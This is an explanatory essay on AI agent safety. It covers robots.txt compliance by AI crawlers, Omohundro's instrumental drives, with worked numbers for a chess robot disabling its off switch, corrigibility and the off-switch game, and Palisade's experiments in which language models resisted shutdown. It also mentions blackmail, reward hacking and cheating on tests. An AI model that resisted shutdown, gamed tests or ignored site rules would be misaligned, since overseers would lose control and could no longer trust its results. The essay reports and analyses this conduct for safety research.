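An agent that satisfies every condition may still worry its user, who cannot see that it satisfies them. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought the hard problems with agents were social. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997), he argued that people need to feel in control of their lives, and asked what would happen to that feeling once programs chose their reading, ranked their mail and answered it for them.

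Norman thought people had good reason to distrust automation. Engineers had a poor record with large, complex systems. Agents would make things harder because different people would write them independently, often without knowing about each other, and the agents' actions were bound to conflict. He asked for built-in safeguards against runaway computation (Shoch and Hupp's emergency stop was one) and for a technical structure that guaranteed everything was under control, though he said this would not be easy.

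Besides the guarantee, Norman wanted reassurance. He thought people should be able to find out what an agent had done for them, and that the agent should take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission. He also thought people should be able to trace its steps and undo any they considered unwarranted. The gym agent told Andrew about the cancellation, so it would have met the first demand, but it would have failed the other two.

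He expected people to want a report of every action at first and to find such reports annoying once they trusted the agent. He compared this to bank statements, which many people want to be able to check even though they seldom find a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because a bank statement error can usually still be reversed a month later, while an agent's mistake may not be. As trust grows and people read fewer reports, they may feel more in control but take longer to notice that something is wrong.

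Norman also warned that people would expect too much of agents. If a program recognises spoken words, people assume that it understands language, and if it seems to have goals, they expect it to understand theirs. A human face makes this worse. He did not think it immoral to give an agent a face, as long as there was no deception, but he advised makers to let people choose to do without one. People who overestimate an agent's understanding are also likely to leave more of a request unsaid.

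Maes and Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, debated publicly in 1997 whether people should delegate to agents at all. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which a person acts on visible objects and sees the result at once, such as by dragging a file into a folder. He wanted software that people could predict and control, and he thought people should remain responsible for what it did. Maes answered that direct manipulation worked for a small, orderly set of files, but people now faced far more information than they could manage by hand, much of it constantly changing. She agreed that users had to be able to understand an agent and overrule it, and Shneiderman could accept automation that ran beneath a display the user controlled.

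By the end, Shneiderman's and Maes's views were fairly close, but both approaches still had a difficulty. People delegate a task because they have no time to do it, so they are unlikely to have much time to check how an agent did it. Shneiderman's approach loses much of the time saved by delegating because the person stays in charge of each step. Maes's approach saves that time but depends on the agent deserving its user's trust.

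### Whom to blame

If that trust turned out to be misplaced, someone would have to pay for the damage. Wobbrock quotes Steven J. Frank's observation that after an injury, courts ask whether the people who made, sold or used a product were at fault. The product matters only as evidence about those people. Frank expected that as machines came to exercise judgement, the standards for judging people and machines would begin to merge.

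Wobbrock examined what existing law could do in the meantime. Under the law of negligence, a designer is liable for harm that a careful person would have foreseen. Agents make harm harder to foresee, because an agent that learns from its user and from other agents may do things its designer never considered. Strict liability avoids this problem by holding the seller of a defective product responsible even if the seller took care. But it applies mainly to products, so Wobbrock had to ask whether an agent is a product or a service. The answer was not obvious for an agent like Night on the Town, which a customer might think of as either a piece of software or a kind of travel clerk.

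He did not want people to stop building agents. His remedies included better testing, reports to users on what their agents had done, limits on agents' power and enforceable privacy rights. He also wanted to end the honour given to the "hacker cowboy", as a social constraint on developers. Legal scholars are still arguing about liability, but the people who ran the web adopted their own custom for visiting programs.

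### Robots.txt, a rule without enforcement

According to Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, the custom dates from 1994, when a Dutch software developer named Martijn Koster proposed that website owners put a small text file, robots.txt, on their sites to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, for instance to build a search engine's index. Koster's proposal became known as the robots exclusion protocol. It was an informal request and could not block a crawler whose operator chose to ignore it. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so it benefits if the file remains only a request, but publishers describe the file in similar terms. A director at *The Telegraph* compared it to a sign that reads "please keep out".

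For a long time, website owners and search companies both had reason to respect the arrangement, because search engines needed pages and website owners needed visitors. AI has weakened that bargain. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 per cent when none did, though Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference. Website owners have responded by asking more crawlers to stay away. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* describes a survey of 100 leading British and American news sites, 79 per cent of which disallowed at least one crawler that gathers text for training AI models.

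Evidence on whether AI crawlers obey websites' instructions is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from studies counting different programs. The best-known crawlers that collect training data have a fairly good record. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the web archive Common Crawl followed the instructions they found. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that other research found moderate compliance among AI bots generally. Some apparent violations came from impostors using a well-known crawler's name.

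TollBit, which charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites and so has a commercial interest in the result, reports worse behaviour. According to its *State of the AI Bots* (2025), 13.26 per cent of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt had closed to them, about four times the earlier share. Digiday reported in February 2026 that TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 30 per cent overall and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks a question.

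Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of the AI page-fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed pages. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files. These figures are not directly comparable with TollBit's earlier ones, so they do not show whether the situation has improved.

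OpenAI argues that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because it visits a page at a person's request. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gives the same reason for generally ignoring the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. TollBit counts any visit to a disallowed page as a violation, whatever the developer's reasoning.

OpenAI's argument has some merit, since nobody expects a person to read robots.txt before opening a page in a browser, and Koster's proposal addressed programs that crawled whole sites on their own. But agents act on somebody's request almost by definition, so exempting all requested visits would release nearly all agents from the custom of following robots.txt. The exemption would also cover a lot of traffic. In the server logs behind Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (2026), ChatGPT-User made about 11,100 visits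 a day to the magazine's site, compared with 790 by the crawler that gathers OpenAI's training data.

In all these cases the developer decides whether the custom applies, and the site owner can only complain, though complaints have some force. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, publicly accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get past robots.txt and removed it from a list of trusted bots. Perplexity disputed the charge. Cloudflare has since gone further. From 15 September 2026, it blocks training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, for any website newly added to its service. Shoch and Hupp made a similar choice when they left the disk software out of their worm, though they were restricting their own program rather than other people's.

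### Agents with no reason to resist

The builders of software agents in the 1990s thought about damage, manners, users' confidence and liability, but hardly at all about agents that might oppose their operators. When Norman wrote of systems that "run amok", he had in mind error, clashes between programs, and malice by whoever sent them. Wobbrock did say that humanity might one day have to share "the throne of cognition" with an artificial intelligence, or even give it up, but his remedies were for agents that break things or intrude.

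This was reasonable for the agents they had. Weld and Etzioni printed all three of Asimov's laws at the head of their paper but dealt only with the first. The third tells a robot to protect its own existence when this does not conflict with the other two. Their softbot had no reason to stay switched on, and its conditions would not easily have given it one. Even a rule such as dont-disturb(the agent is running) would restrict only the agent's own actions, so it would stop the agent from shutting itself down but would not stop anyone else from doing so.

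Weld and Etzioni considered extending such conditions to other people, so that an agent would try to prevent anyone from breaking them. Under that version, the agent would have to stop its operator from switching it off.

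## Why would an agent with a harmless goal behave antisocially?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, protect their goals and acquire resources, even if those goals were harmless. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". He therefore thought an agent could come to guard its off-switch even without a condition like the one Weld and Etzioni considered.

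Omohundro (2008) introduced the argument with a chess-playing robot. He wrote that without special precautions, the robot "will resist being turned off", break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

### How a chess robot reaches for the plug

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the robot chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that does not. This undermines the assurance roboticists often give nervous onlookers, that they can always unplug a machine. Nobody has to program the robot to fear death, because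 staying on is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues to help achieve another goal.

The same reasoning produces several other instrumental goals:

- Keeping its goal. If an engineer tried to make the robot play checkers as well, it would end up playing less chess, so it would resist the change.
- Copying itself. Copies can play more games, and losing any one of them matters less.
- Acquiring resources. More computing power improves its play, and money buys chess books and tutors. Breaking into computers and robbing banks are ways to get them.

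Even a small chance of being switched off can give the robot a reason to resist, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 games if people leave it on, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they will switch it off before it plays any. It could disable the switch, but the work would leave it time for ten fewer games. It would then expect to play 990 games, compared with an average of 950 if it left the switch alone.

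Leave the switch alone: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 games

Disable the switch: 1,000 − 10 = 990 games

The robot disables the switch. Its builders might respond by subtracting 100 from its score for this. Disabling the switch is then worth 890, less than the 950 for leaving it alone, so the robot no longer disables it.

The penalty works only because a shutdown was unlikely. If the chance of one rises to 50 per cent, leaving the switch alone is worth 500 and disabling it is still worth 890, so the robot again disables the switch. The tipping point is 11 per cent, where the robot expects to lose 110 games to a shutdown, the same as it loses to the work and the penalty combined. The penalty therefore stops working when people begin to suspect that something is wrong, because that is when they are most likely to use the switch.

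### The sociopath and the remedy

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference lecture in Memphis, compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot has the single-mindedness that Ulric Neisser had noticed in computers, but Omohundro did not mean that it would be cruel. Its utility function contains only chess, so a robbery counts against a plan only if it might lead to fewer games. According to a critical blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), Omohundro claims that the goals of such systems "will always justify the means".

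Omohundro credited laws and enforcement with usually keeping human sociopaths from doing harm. He cited estimates that sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population, 20 per cent of prisoners and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. The chess robot would also respond to punishment if being punished meant playing less chess. Omohundro thought a criminal AI system might even agree to add law-abiding terms to its own utility function to stay out of prison. The robot would therefore obey the law as long as it expected to be caught breaking it, even though conscience and custom would not restrain it.

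He therefore proposed that designers add prosocial terms to the robot's utility function, so that it gives weight to other people's interests, and that society build a system of law and enforcement for machines like the one it has for people. A prosocial term covers more cases than a penalty for a single act. If the utility function values the roboticist's life, any plan that endangers the roboticist scores lower, whatever the method.

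Omohundro knew that neither part would be easy. In the Memphis lecture he imagined designers giving a system a kind of revulsion to changing its own code. The system might then build a proxy to do the forbidden work for it, and he compared blocking such routes one at a time to whacking moles. Enforcement is also difficult because, as Omohundro (2013) pointed out in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, harmful systems do not have to observe safety limits and can use their resources more efficiently, so safe systems need more resources just to keep up.

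### Bostrom's two theses

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom first argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He called this the orthogonality thesis. With it, he tried to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to outwit its makers, like the chess robot, would also be clever enough to see that chess is not worth a murder.

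Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be very skilled at these and use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. He drew support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan very well but lack the ability to grasp them.

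The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom added that it doesn't imply engineers could easily give a very intelligent machine any goal they liked. It also doesn't imply which goals they are likely to give it. Someone can accept the thesis and still expect developers to produce machines with decent goals, but can't rely on intelligence alone to make those goals decent.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis restates Omohundro's argument more cautiously. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He observed that people do not have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

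He also described when each instrumental goal applies. An agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy if something else will pursue the same goal. An agent may deliberately change its final goal, for example to convince others that it will keep a promise. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it faces rivals as strong as itself or cannot easily acquire resources.

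Giving an agent a modest goal does not necessarily limit the resources it will use. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but a pure maximiser with no better way to pursue its goal would keep checking. This would not happen if the agent stopped once it was sure enough, or if its goal penalised further checks.

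The most worrying consequence is that even years of good behaviour may be weak evidence of what an agent would do with more power. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with people because cooperation is currently the best way to get more digits. If it later found that it could get more by other means, its behaviour would change at once.

### What the formal work proves

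These arguments were in ordinary prose until *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the claim about resources into theorems. Its model divides the universe into regions. An agent scores each region by its final state and picks the plan with the highest total score. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and having more resources never removes an option.

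The main theorem concerns a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. If taking resources from that region yields at least as many as it uses, and the agent could score higher elsewhere with those resources than without them, then every best plan takes something from the region. The result still holds if the region's state slightly affects the score, as long as the agent has more to gain elsewhere.

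Their "Bit Universe" illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits, each 0, 1 or X (burnt out). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into X, and it can spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its own region is 0 0, and a neighbouring region it does not care about is 1 0. Using only its own region, it could burn one bit and flip the other, for a score of 1. If it instead burns both of the neighbour's bits, it can flip both of its own and score 2, leaving the neighbour with X X.

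In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use up more than it gains, however much is available elsewhere. They used this result to answer critics who had argued that a powerful machine would leave people alone because space has plenty of resources. They thought the condition unlikely to hold for the Earth, where a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Other critics had argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. In the model, this is true only while trade yields more than force, as it would for an agent no stronger than the people it deals with.

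The theorems are easy to prove, and their conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. In the model, the agent always finds the best plan, however much computation that would take, and the regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely, for example by a rule that it loses all useful actions if some region enters a certain state. The mathematics therefore supports the claim about resources much better than the claim about off-switches. It also cannot show that an actual machine resembles the agent in the model, since a machine with limited foresight might never find the plan that takes everything from its neighbour.

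### Must an agent have one fixed goal?

Richard Loosemore, a computer scientist at Wells College in New York State, rejected this whole account. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he complained that writers stated categorically what future machines "will" do, although nobody had built one or had a complete theory of how to build one. He quoted Omohundro's opening lines about the chess robot as an example.

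He had a point about the wording, because "will" is too strong for a tendency that other parts of a design might outweigh. But Omohundro did add the condition "without special precautions", and Bostrom wrote only of what is likely. With that condition, how alarming the claim is depends on how difficult the precautions are, which the chess robot example does not show. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had seen no evidence that giving machines goals aligned with human values was extremely hard, although simple proposals tended to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

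Loosemore's larger objection was to the design these writers assumed, in which a machine stores its goals as explicit statements, calculates how well each plan serves them and carries out the best one. In his alternative, which he called swarm relaxation, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Such a system has no single goal statement that a programmer could get wrong, and context affects every decision. He knew of no machine of the first kind that could function at a human level, but he counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of the second.

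Present-day language models are closer to Loosemore's second design, swarm relaxation, than to his first, since no line of their code states a goal. This weakens any direct inference from the chess robot to a language model. But people also avoid death, save money and resist brainwashing, partly because doing so helps them get whatever else they want. Omohundro claimed that the drives apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies and bacteria. If Loosemore is right about how people work, swarm relaxation leaves instrumental goals in place and adds other motives that can outweigh them, which is roughly what Omohundro wanted prosocial terms to do.

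Omohundro also argued that machines would move towards the chess robot's design even if they did not start there. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, wasting money on each leg. He reasoned that a machine able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and that once it had removed them all, it would act as if it were maximising a utility function. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, added that designers would have their own motives for making systems approximately rational, at a time when military and economic pressures were speeding up development.

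Bostrom doubted part of this, because an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it does not expect anyone to exploit them, and removing them takes effort. An agent could also be perfectly consistent and still prefer to let people switch it off, so consistency alone does not make an agent behave like the chess robot. The subtitle of Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) advises against giving a highly general AI a utility function. Benson-Tilsen and Soares listed much the same option, along with finding a better goal.

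Loosemore also criticised the story behind his title, in which a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thought it incoherent to call a machine superintelligent if it could not see that its programmers did not intend this. They could tell it that its reasoning had gone wrong, and for the story to continue, the machine would have to reply that it does not care, despite knowing that all reasoning sometimes goes wrong.

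Defenders of the story accept that the machine could understand that its programmers intended a different goal and still not care. It would have no reason to adopt the intended goal, because doing so would score badly by the goal it already has. People can also understand what others want without being moved to do it, as fraudsters do. Loosemore's machine would treat a protest from its programmers as evidence that it had made a mistake. That would be a good design, but someone still has to work out how to build it.

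### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave this aim its name. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and the University of Oxford. A corrigible agent should accept correction or shutdown, and preferably help with it. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any agents it creates.

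Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive its programmers or resist shutdown, and they opposed using penalties to get one. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goal has a reason to make them believe the goal is already what they intended. A penalty for deception only gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty doesn't count as deception. In the chess example, a penalty of 1,000 would stop the robot from disabling its switch, however likely shutdown was, but the robot could still talk the roboticist out of pressing it.

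"Corrigibility" studies the problem on a small scale, using an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions. One applies if nobody presses the button, and the other applies if somebody does and rewards the agent for shutting down. The paper proves that if this reward is too low, the agent will use resources to prevent people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will use resources to make them press it.

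The chess robot example shows why, if we remove the penalty and return to a 5 per cent chance of shutdown. Disabling the switch still means giving up ten games. We also assume that the robot can behave alarmingly enough to make people certain to switch it off, and that doing so also means giving up the equivalent of ten games. The table gives the expected score for each choice at three levels of reward.

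| Reward for shutting down | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Provoke a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 975 | 990 | 490 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 990 |
| 1,500 | 1,025 | 990 | 1,490 |

If the reward for being switched off is 500, the robot disables the switch. If it is 1,500, the robot frightens people into using the switch. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that scores more by being switched off might deliberately do harm to make that happen. A reward of 1,000 equals what the robot would score if nobody used the switch, so it gains nothing from either kind of interference. Unlike the penalty, this reward works just as well if the chance of a shutdown rises to 50 per cent, because the robot scores 1,000 either way.

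An indifferent robot is still not corrigible. Suppose the wire to the switch corrodes, and mending it would mean giving up one game. The robot would score 999 if it mended the wire and 1,000 if it did not, so it would let the switch fail. People would lose control of the robot even though it was not trying to escape. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements, and they described even this simplified problem as wide open.

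*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite approach of making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped human control and could reach its off-button, it would press the button and do no more harm, so the goal would act as a tripwire. The danger that Soares and colleagues identified returns if the agent cannot reach the button and has to get people to press it. The paper acknowledges this problem but argues that it is less serious than it looks.

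### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for an agent that would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the switch, it can switch itself off, or it can defer by proposing the action and leaving the human free to press the switch. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but it isn't sure what that is.

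Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20.

Act at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2

Switch itself off: 0

Defer to a well-informed human: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. When the human reaches for the switch, this robot can learn something about whether its action is worth taking. The chess robot could learn nothing useful from this, because its score does not depend on what the roboticist wants.

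The result depends on the robot's doubt and the human's judgement. The next table adds two more confident robots and a human who decides wrongly one time in five, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
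| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that takes its goal for granted gains nothing by deferring even to a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human might err, such a robot has an incentive to disable its off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the outcome as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

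The row for 90 per cent shows that some doubt may not be enough. That robot acts at once because it trusts its own estimate more than it trusts a human who errs a fifth of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result with a different model. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human is fallible, the paper proves that the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but not that uncertainty is enough.

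The more an agent learns about what people want, the less it gains by asking them. That would be harmless if it had learned correctly, but an agent that had confidently learned the wrong thing would stop deferring to people just when they needed it to.

Soares and colleagues raised a related problem a year before the off-switch game appeared. They imagined an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what satisfies them. It would be keen to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet would still resist attempts to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to the goal itself. The off-switch game avoids this only by assuming that the robot's goal is whatever the human wants, and that the human's choices are good evidence of it.

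### Do language models resist being switched off?

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models learned that the machine was about to shut down. Some interfered with the shutdown and went on to finish the problems. Over more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, the rate of interference varied widely between models. Some interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs even with an explicit instruction not to. The models that sometimes interfered included xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

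Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, disputed that this was self-preservation. They suggested that the models had received two orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which mattered more. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in their tests. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on a wider range of models, which reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. Models interfered more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions written by an operator, than when it was in the user's message, although developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight.

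So ambiguity probably explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. The rest could have several causes. Developers reward models during training for completing tasks, which might teach them to get past anything that interrupts a task. Models also learn from human writing, much of it about people and fictional robots that do not want to die. The causes are similarly uncertain in experiments where models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

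Omohundro's argument does not require a wish to survive. A model that interferes with a shutdown only to finish its maths problems behaves as the chess robot would, even if it has no utility function and has not calculated the benefit of resisting. The chess robot resists because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal, so researchers can test the comparison by varying how much work the model has left. If the model resists when problems remain and accepts a shutdown once it has solved the last one, its behaviour fits an instrumental goal. If it still resists with nothing left to do, the cause is more likely something it picked up in training. If the wording of the instruction matters more than the amount of work left, the comparison with the chess robot explains that model's behaviour poorly.

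## Why would an AI use loopholes that people leave alone?

The chess robot breaks into other computers to win more games. An AI system could also do harm without any such plan, by reaching its goal in a way that nobody thought to rule out. Bruce Schneier, the security writer who later commented on the gym case, wrote about this risk in *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Schneier (2021) predicted that AI systems would exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems faster and on a larger scale than people can, even if nobody intended any harm. Of the early warnings, this one comes closest to the worry about insulated agents, because Schneier also asked what keeps people from exploiting such weaknesses and whether it would hold back a machine.

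### From software to tax law

Schneier defined a hack as a clever exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. The system allows the hack, but its designers neither intended nor anticipated it. He distinguished hacking from cheating because a hacker follows the rules while defeating their purpose. He admitted the definition was subjective.

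The definition also applies to systems other than computers. Tax law takes in a year's financial information and produces an amount owed, much as a program would, and it has bugs too. An error in the American tax law of 2017 classed military death benefits as earned income, and some bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier called this a bug but not a vulnerability, since nobody could use it to pay less. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a vulnerability that let companies combine subsidiaries in Ireland and the Netherlands to move profits to places with little or no tax, which none of the countries' lawmakers intended. Tax lawyers and accountants look for such gaps for a living.

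Schneier also found hacks in markets, politics and sport. His examples include high-frequency trading and gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side. Another is the curved hockey stick, which made shots faster and the game more dangerous. The rules at the time did not mention the shape of sticks.

Someone might give an AI the world's tax codes and tell it to find profitable loopholes, or the AI might use a loophole unasked while doing some other task. Schneier thought unrequested hacks were more dangerous because people might never know about them. Someone who asks for loopholes at least knows that they are being used, and legislators could ask an AI to find the loopholes in a bill before they pass it. If the gym story is true, nobody asked for the advance bookings, and Andrew learned of the flaw only because the agent told him.

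### Blocks, vacuum cleaners and Volkswagens

Schneier's best evidence that AIs find hacks nobody asked for was reward hacking, the problem Wiener had foreseen in his war game. Developers often train an AI by letting it try many actions and reinforcing those that earn a high score. The score only approximates what the developers want, so training also reinforces any behaviour that raises the score without achieving their goal.

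In one experiment, an AI was supposed to stack blocks, and its score depended on the height of the bottom face of one block. Suppose each block is 5 centimetres tall.

On the table, right way up: bottom face at 0 cm

On top of another block: bottom face at 5 cm

On the table, upside down: bottom face at 5 cm

One AI earned as much reward for turning a block over as for stacking it, and learned to turn it over. In 2018, a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he trained an AI with a reward for not setting off the vacuum's bumper sensors. The AI learned to drive the vacuum backwards, because there were no sensors on the back.

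Both machines defeated their designers' purpose without any information about it. The vacuum was trained on sensor readings, with no information about furniture. Schneier conceded that most known examples came from simulations, where programmers can state all the rules. Anyone watching would also have spotted these two hacks quickly. He worried more about hacks with subtle effects, which he illustrated with a case of human cheating.

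Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise an emissions test and switch on the full emissions controls only during one. On the road the cars performed better, but they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed. This came to light in 2015, after scientists at West Virginia University had tested the cars on the road, where the software did not detect a test. Schneier argued that a person could not design such software without understanding that it was cheating, but an AI could. If the AI's goal is to maximise performance and pass the test, a car that is clean only during the test satisfies it.

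To arrive at that design, the AI would need a way to tell a test from ordinary driving, which a car's sensors could provide. It would also need to gain by behaving differently, as it would if its goal counted emissions only during tests. Programmers who remember Volkswagen could forbid this trick, but Schneier expected there would always be others they had not anticipated.

### Do people leave loopholes alone?

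Schneier noted that people leave much unsaid when they state goals. Someone who asks a colleague for coffee doesn't add that the colleague shouldn't buy a plantation or snatch a cup from the nearest person. The colleague fills such gaps with context and goodwill. Even sociopaths, who lack that goodwill, are limited by worries about reputation and punishment, by conflicting impulses, and by time. Schneier argued that AI systems would not have the same limits, so they would find and use hacks that people would not.

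Schneier was right that goals are nearly always incomplete, but he overstated the reason. He cited Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent, and said he believed something similar was true of systems in general. Gödel's result applies to certain formal systems that can express basic arithmetic, and the gaps it guarantees are statements that a system can neither prove nor disprove, not opportunities for profit. Schneier's point holds without Gödel, because people write most rules without foreseeing every case.

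The claim about goodwill fits the coffee example much better than the tax one. Schneier himself calls people "natural hackers" and says thousands of professionals search the tax code for gaps. The Volkswagen engineers who cheated on emissions tests understood the context. People tend to show goodwill to colleagues and friends, and much less to a tax office or a rival team. Tax offices have been protected largely because, as Schneier wrote, finding a new hack takes expertise, time, creativity and luck.

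An AI could cause trouble even if it were as considerate as a tax lawyer, just by finding loopholes faster. Authorities can close a few loopholes a year, but Schneier doubted that any government could cope with hundreds at once. Making the AI more considerate would help only if it then refused its operator's orders to look for loopholes.

Limited time restricts everyone, whatever their character, and cheap computing directly eases that limit. Reputation and punishment, which also hold sociopaths back, work only on someone who expects to lose something by them, but that can include a machine without a conscience, such as Omohundro's chess robot.

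Schneier also mentioned a comparison between corporations and immortal sociopaths. He thought it went only so far, because corporations consist of people who make the decisions. The comparison fits better as a company hands more of those decisions to AI agents.

### The protection of vagueness

Schneier expected this to happen gradually. He reasoned that before an AI could look for hacks in a system, someone had to put the system's rules into a form that a computer could process, set a goal and provide feedback on progress. This is easy for the board game Go and hard for a hockey match, where an AI would have to understand the players' bodies and the flight of the puck. Tax law falls in between, because it contains formulas but also vague wording. Schneier therefore thought that ambiguity would protect most human systems for some time and that tax lawyers would keep their jobs. He expected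 the first AI hacks in finance, where the rules suit computers best.

Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that systems governed by flexible norms are more vulnerable to hacking than those with rigid rules, because flexible norms leave more room for interpretation. Both claims can be true, because vague rules have more loopholes, but a hacker has to understand the rules to find those loopholes, and the AI systems of 2021 understood vague rules poorly. If AI systems came to understand them well, vagueness would no longer protect against AI hackers and would give them more to exploit.

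This has largely changed, because language models take instructions in ordinary words and can work with rules that nobody has translated into code. Andrew, for example, did not give his agent a formal model of the gym. Schneier knew of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, but described such systems as engaged in "sophisticated statistical parroting". He thought machines that might learn human values by reading humanity's writings were many years away. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values this way, although they may not act on them.

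His condition about feedback has held up better. An agent that writes software can test its program, and an agent that runs a shop can check its bank balance. Someone looking for a loophole in the legislative process might wait years to find out whether it works. Ambiguity may therefore still offer some protection in politics, but because feedback is slow rather than because an AI cannot read the rules.

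### A test that cheating made unreadable

Software tests give the kind of quick feedback that Schneier had in mind, and models do exploit them. METR, a research organisation that measures AI models' abilities, has over 100 software tasks. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses them to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

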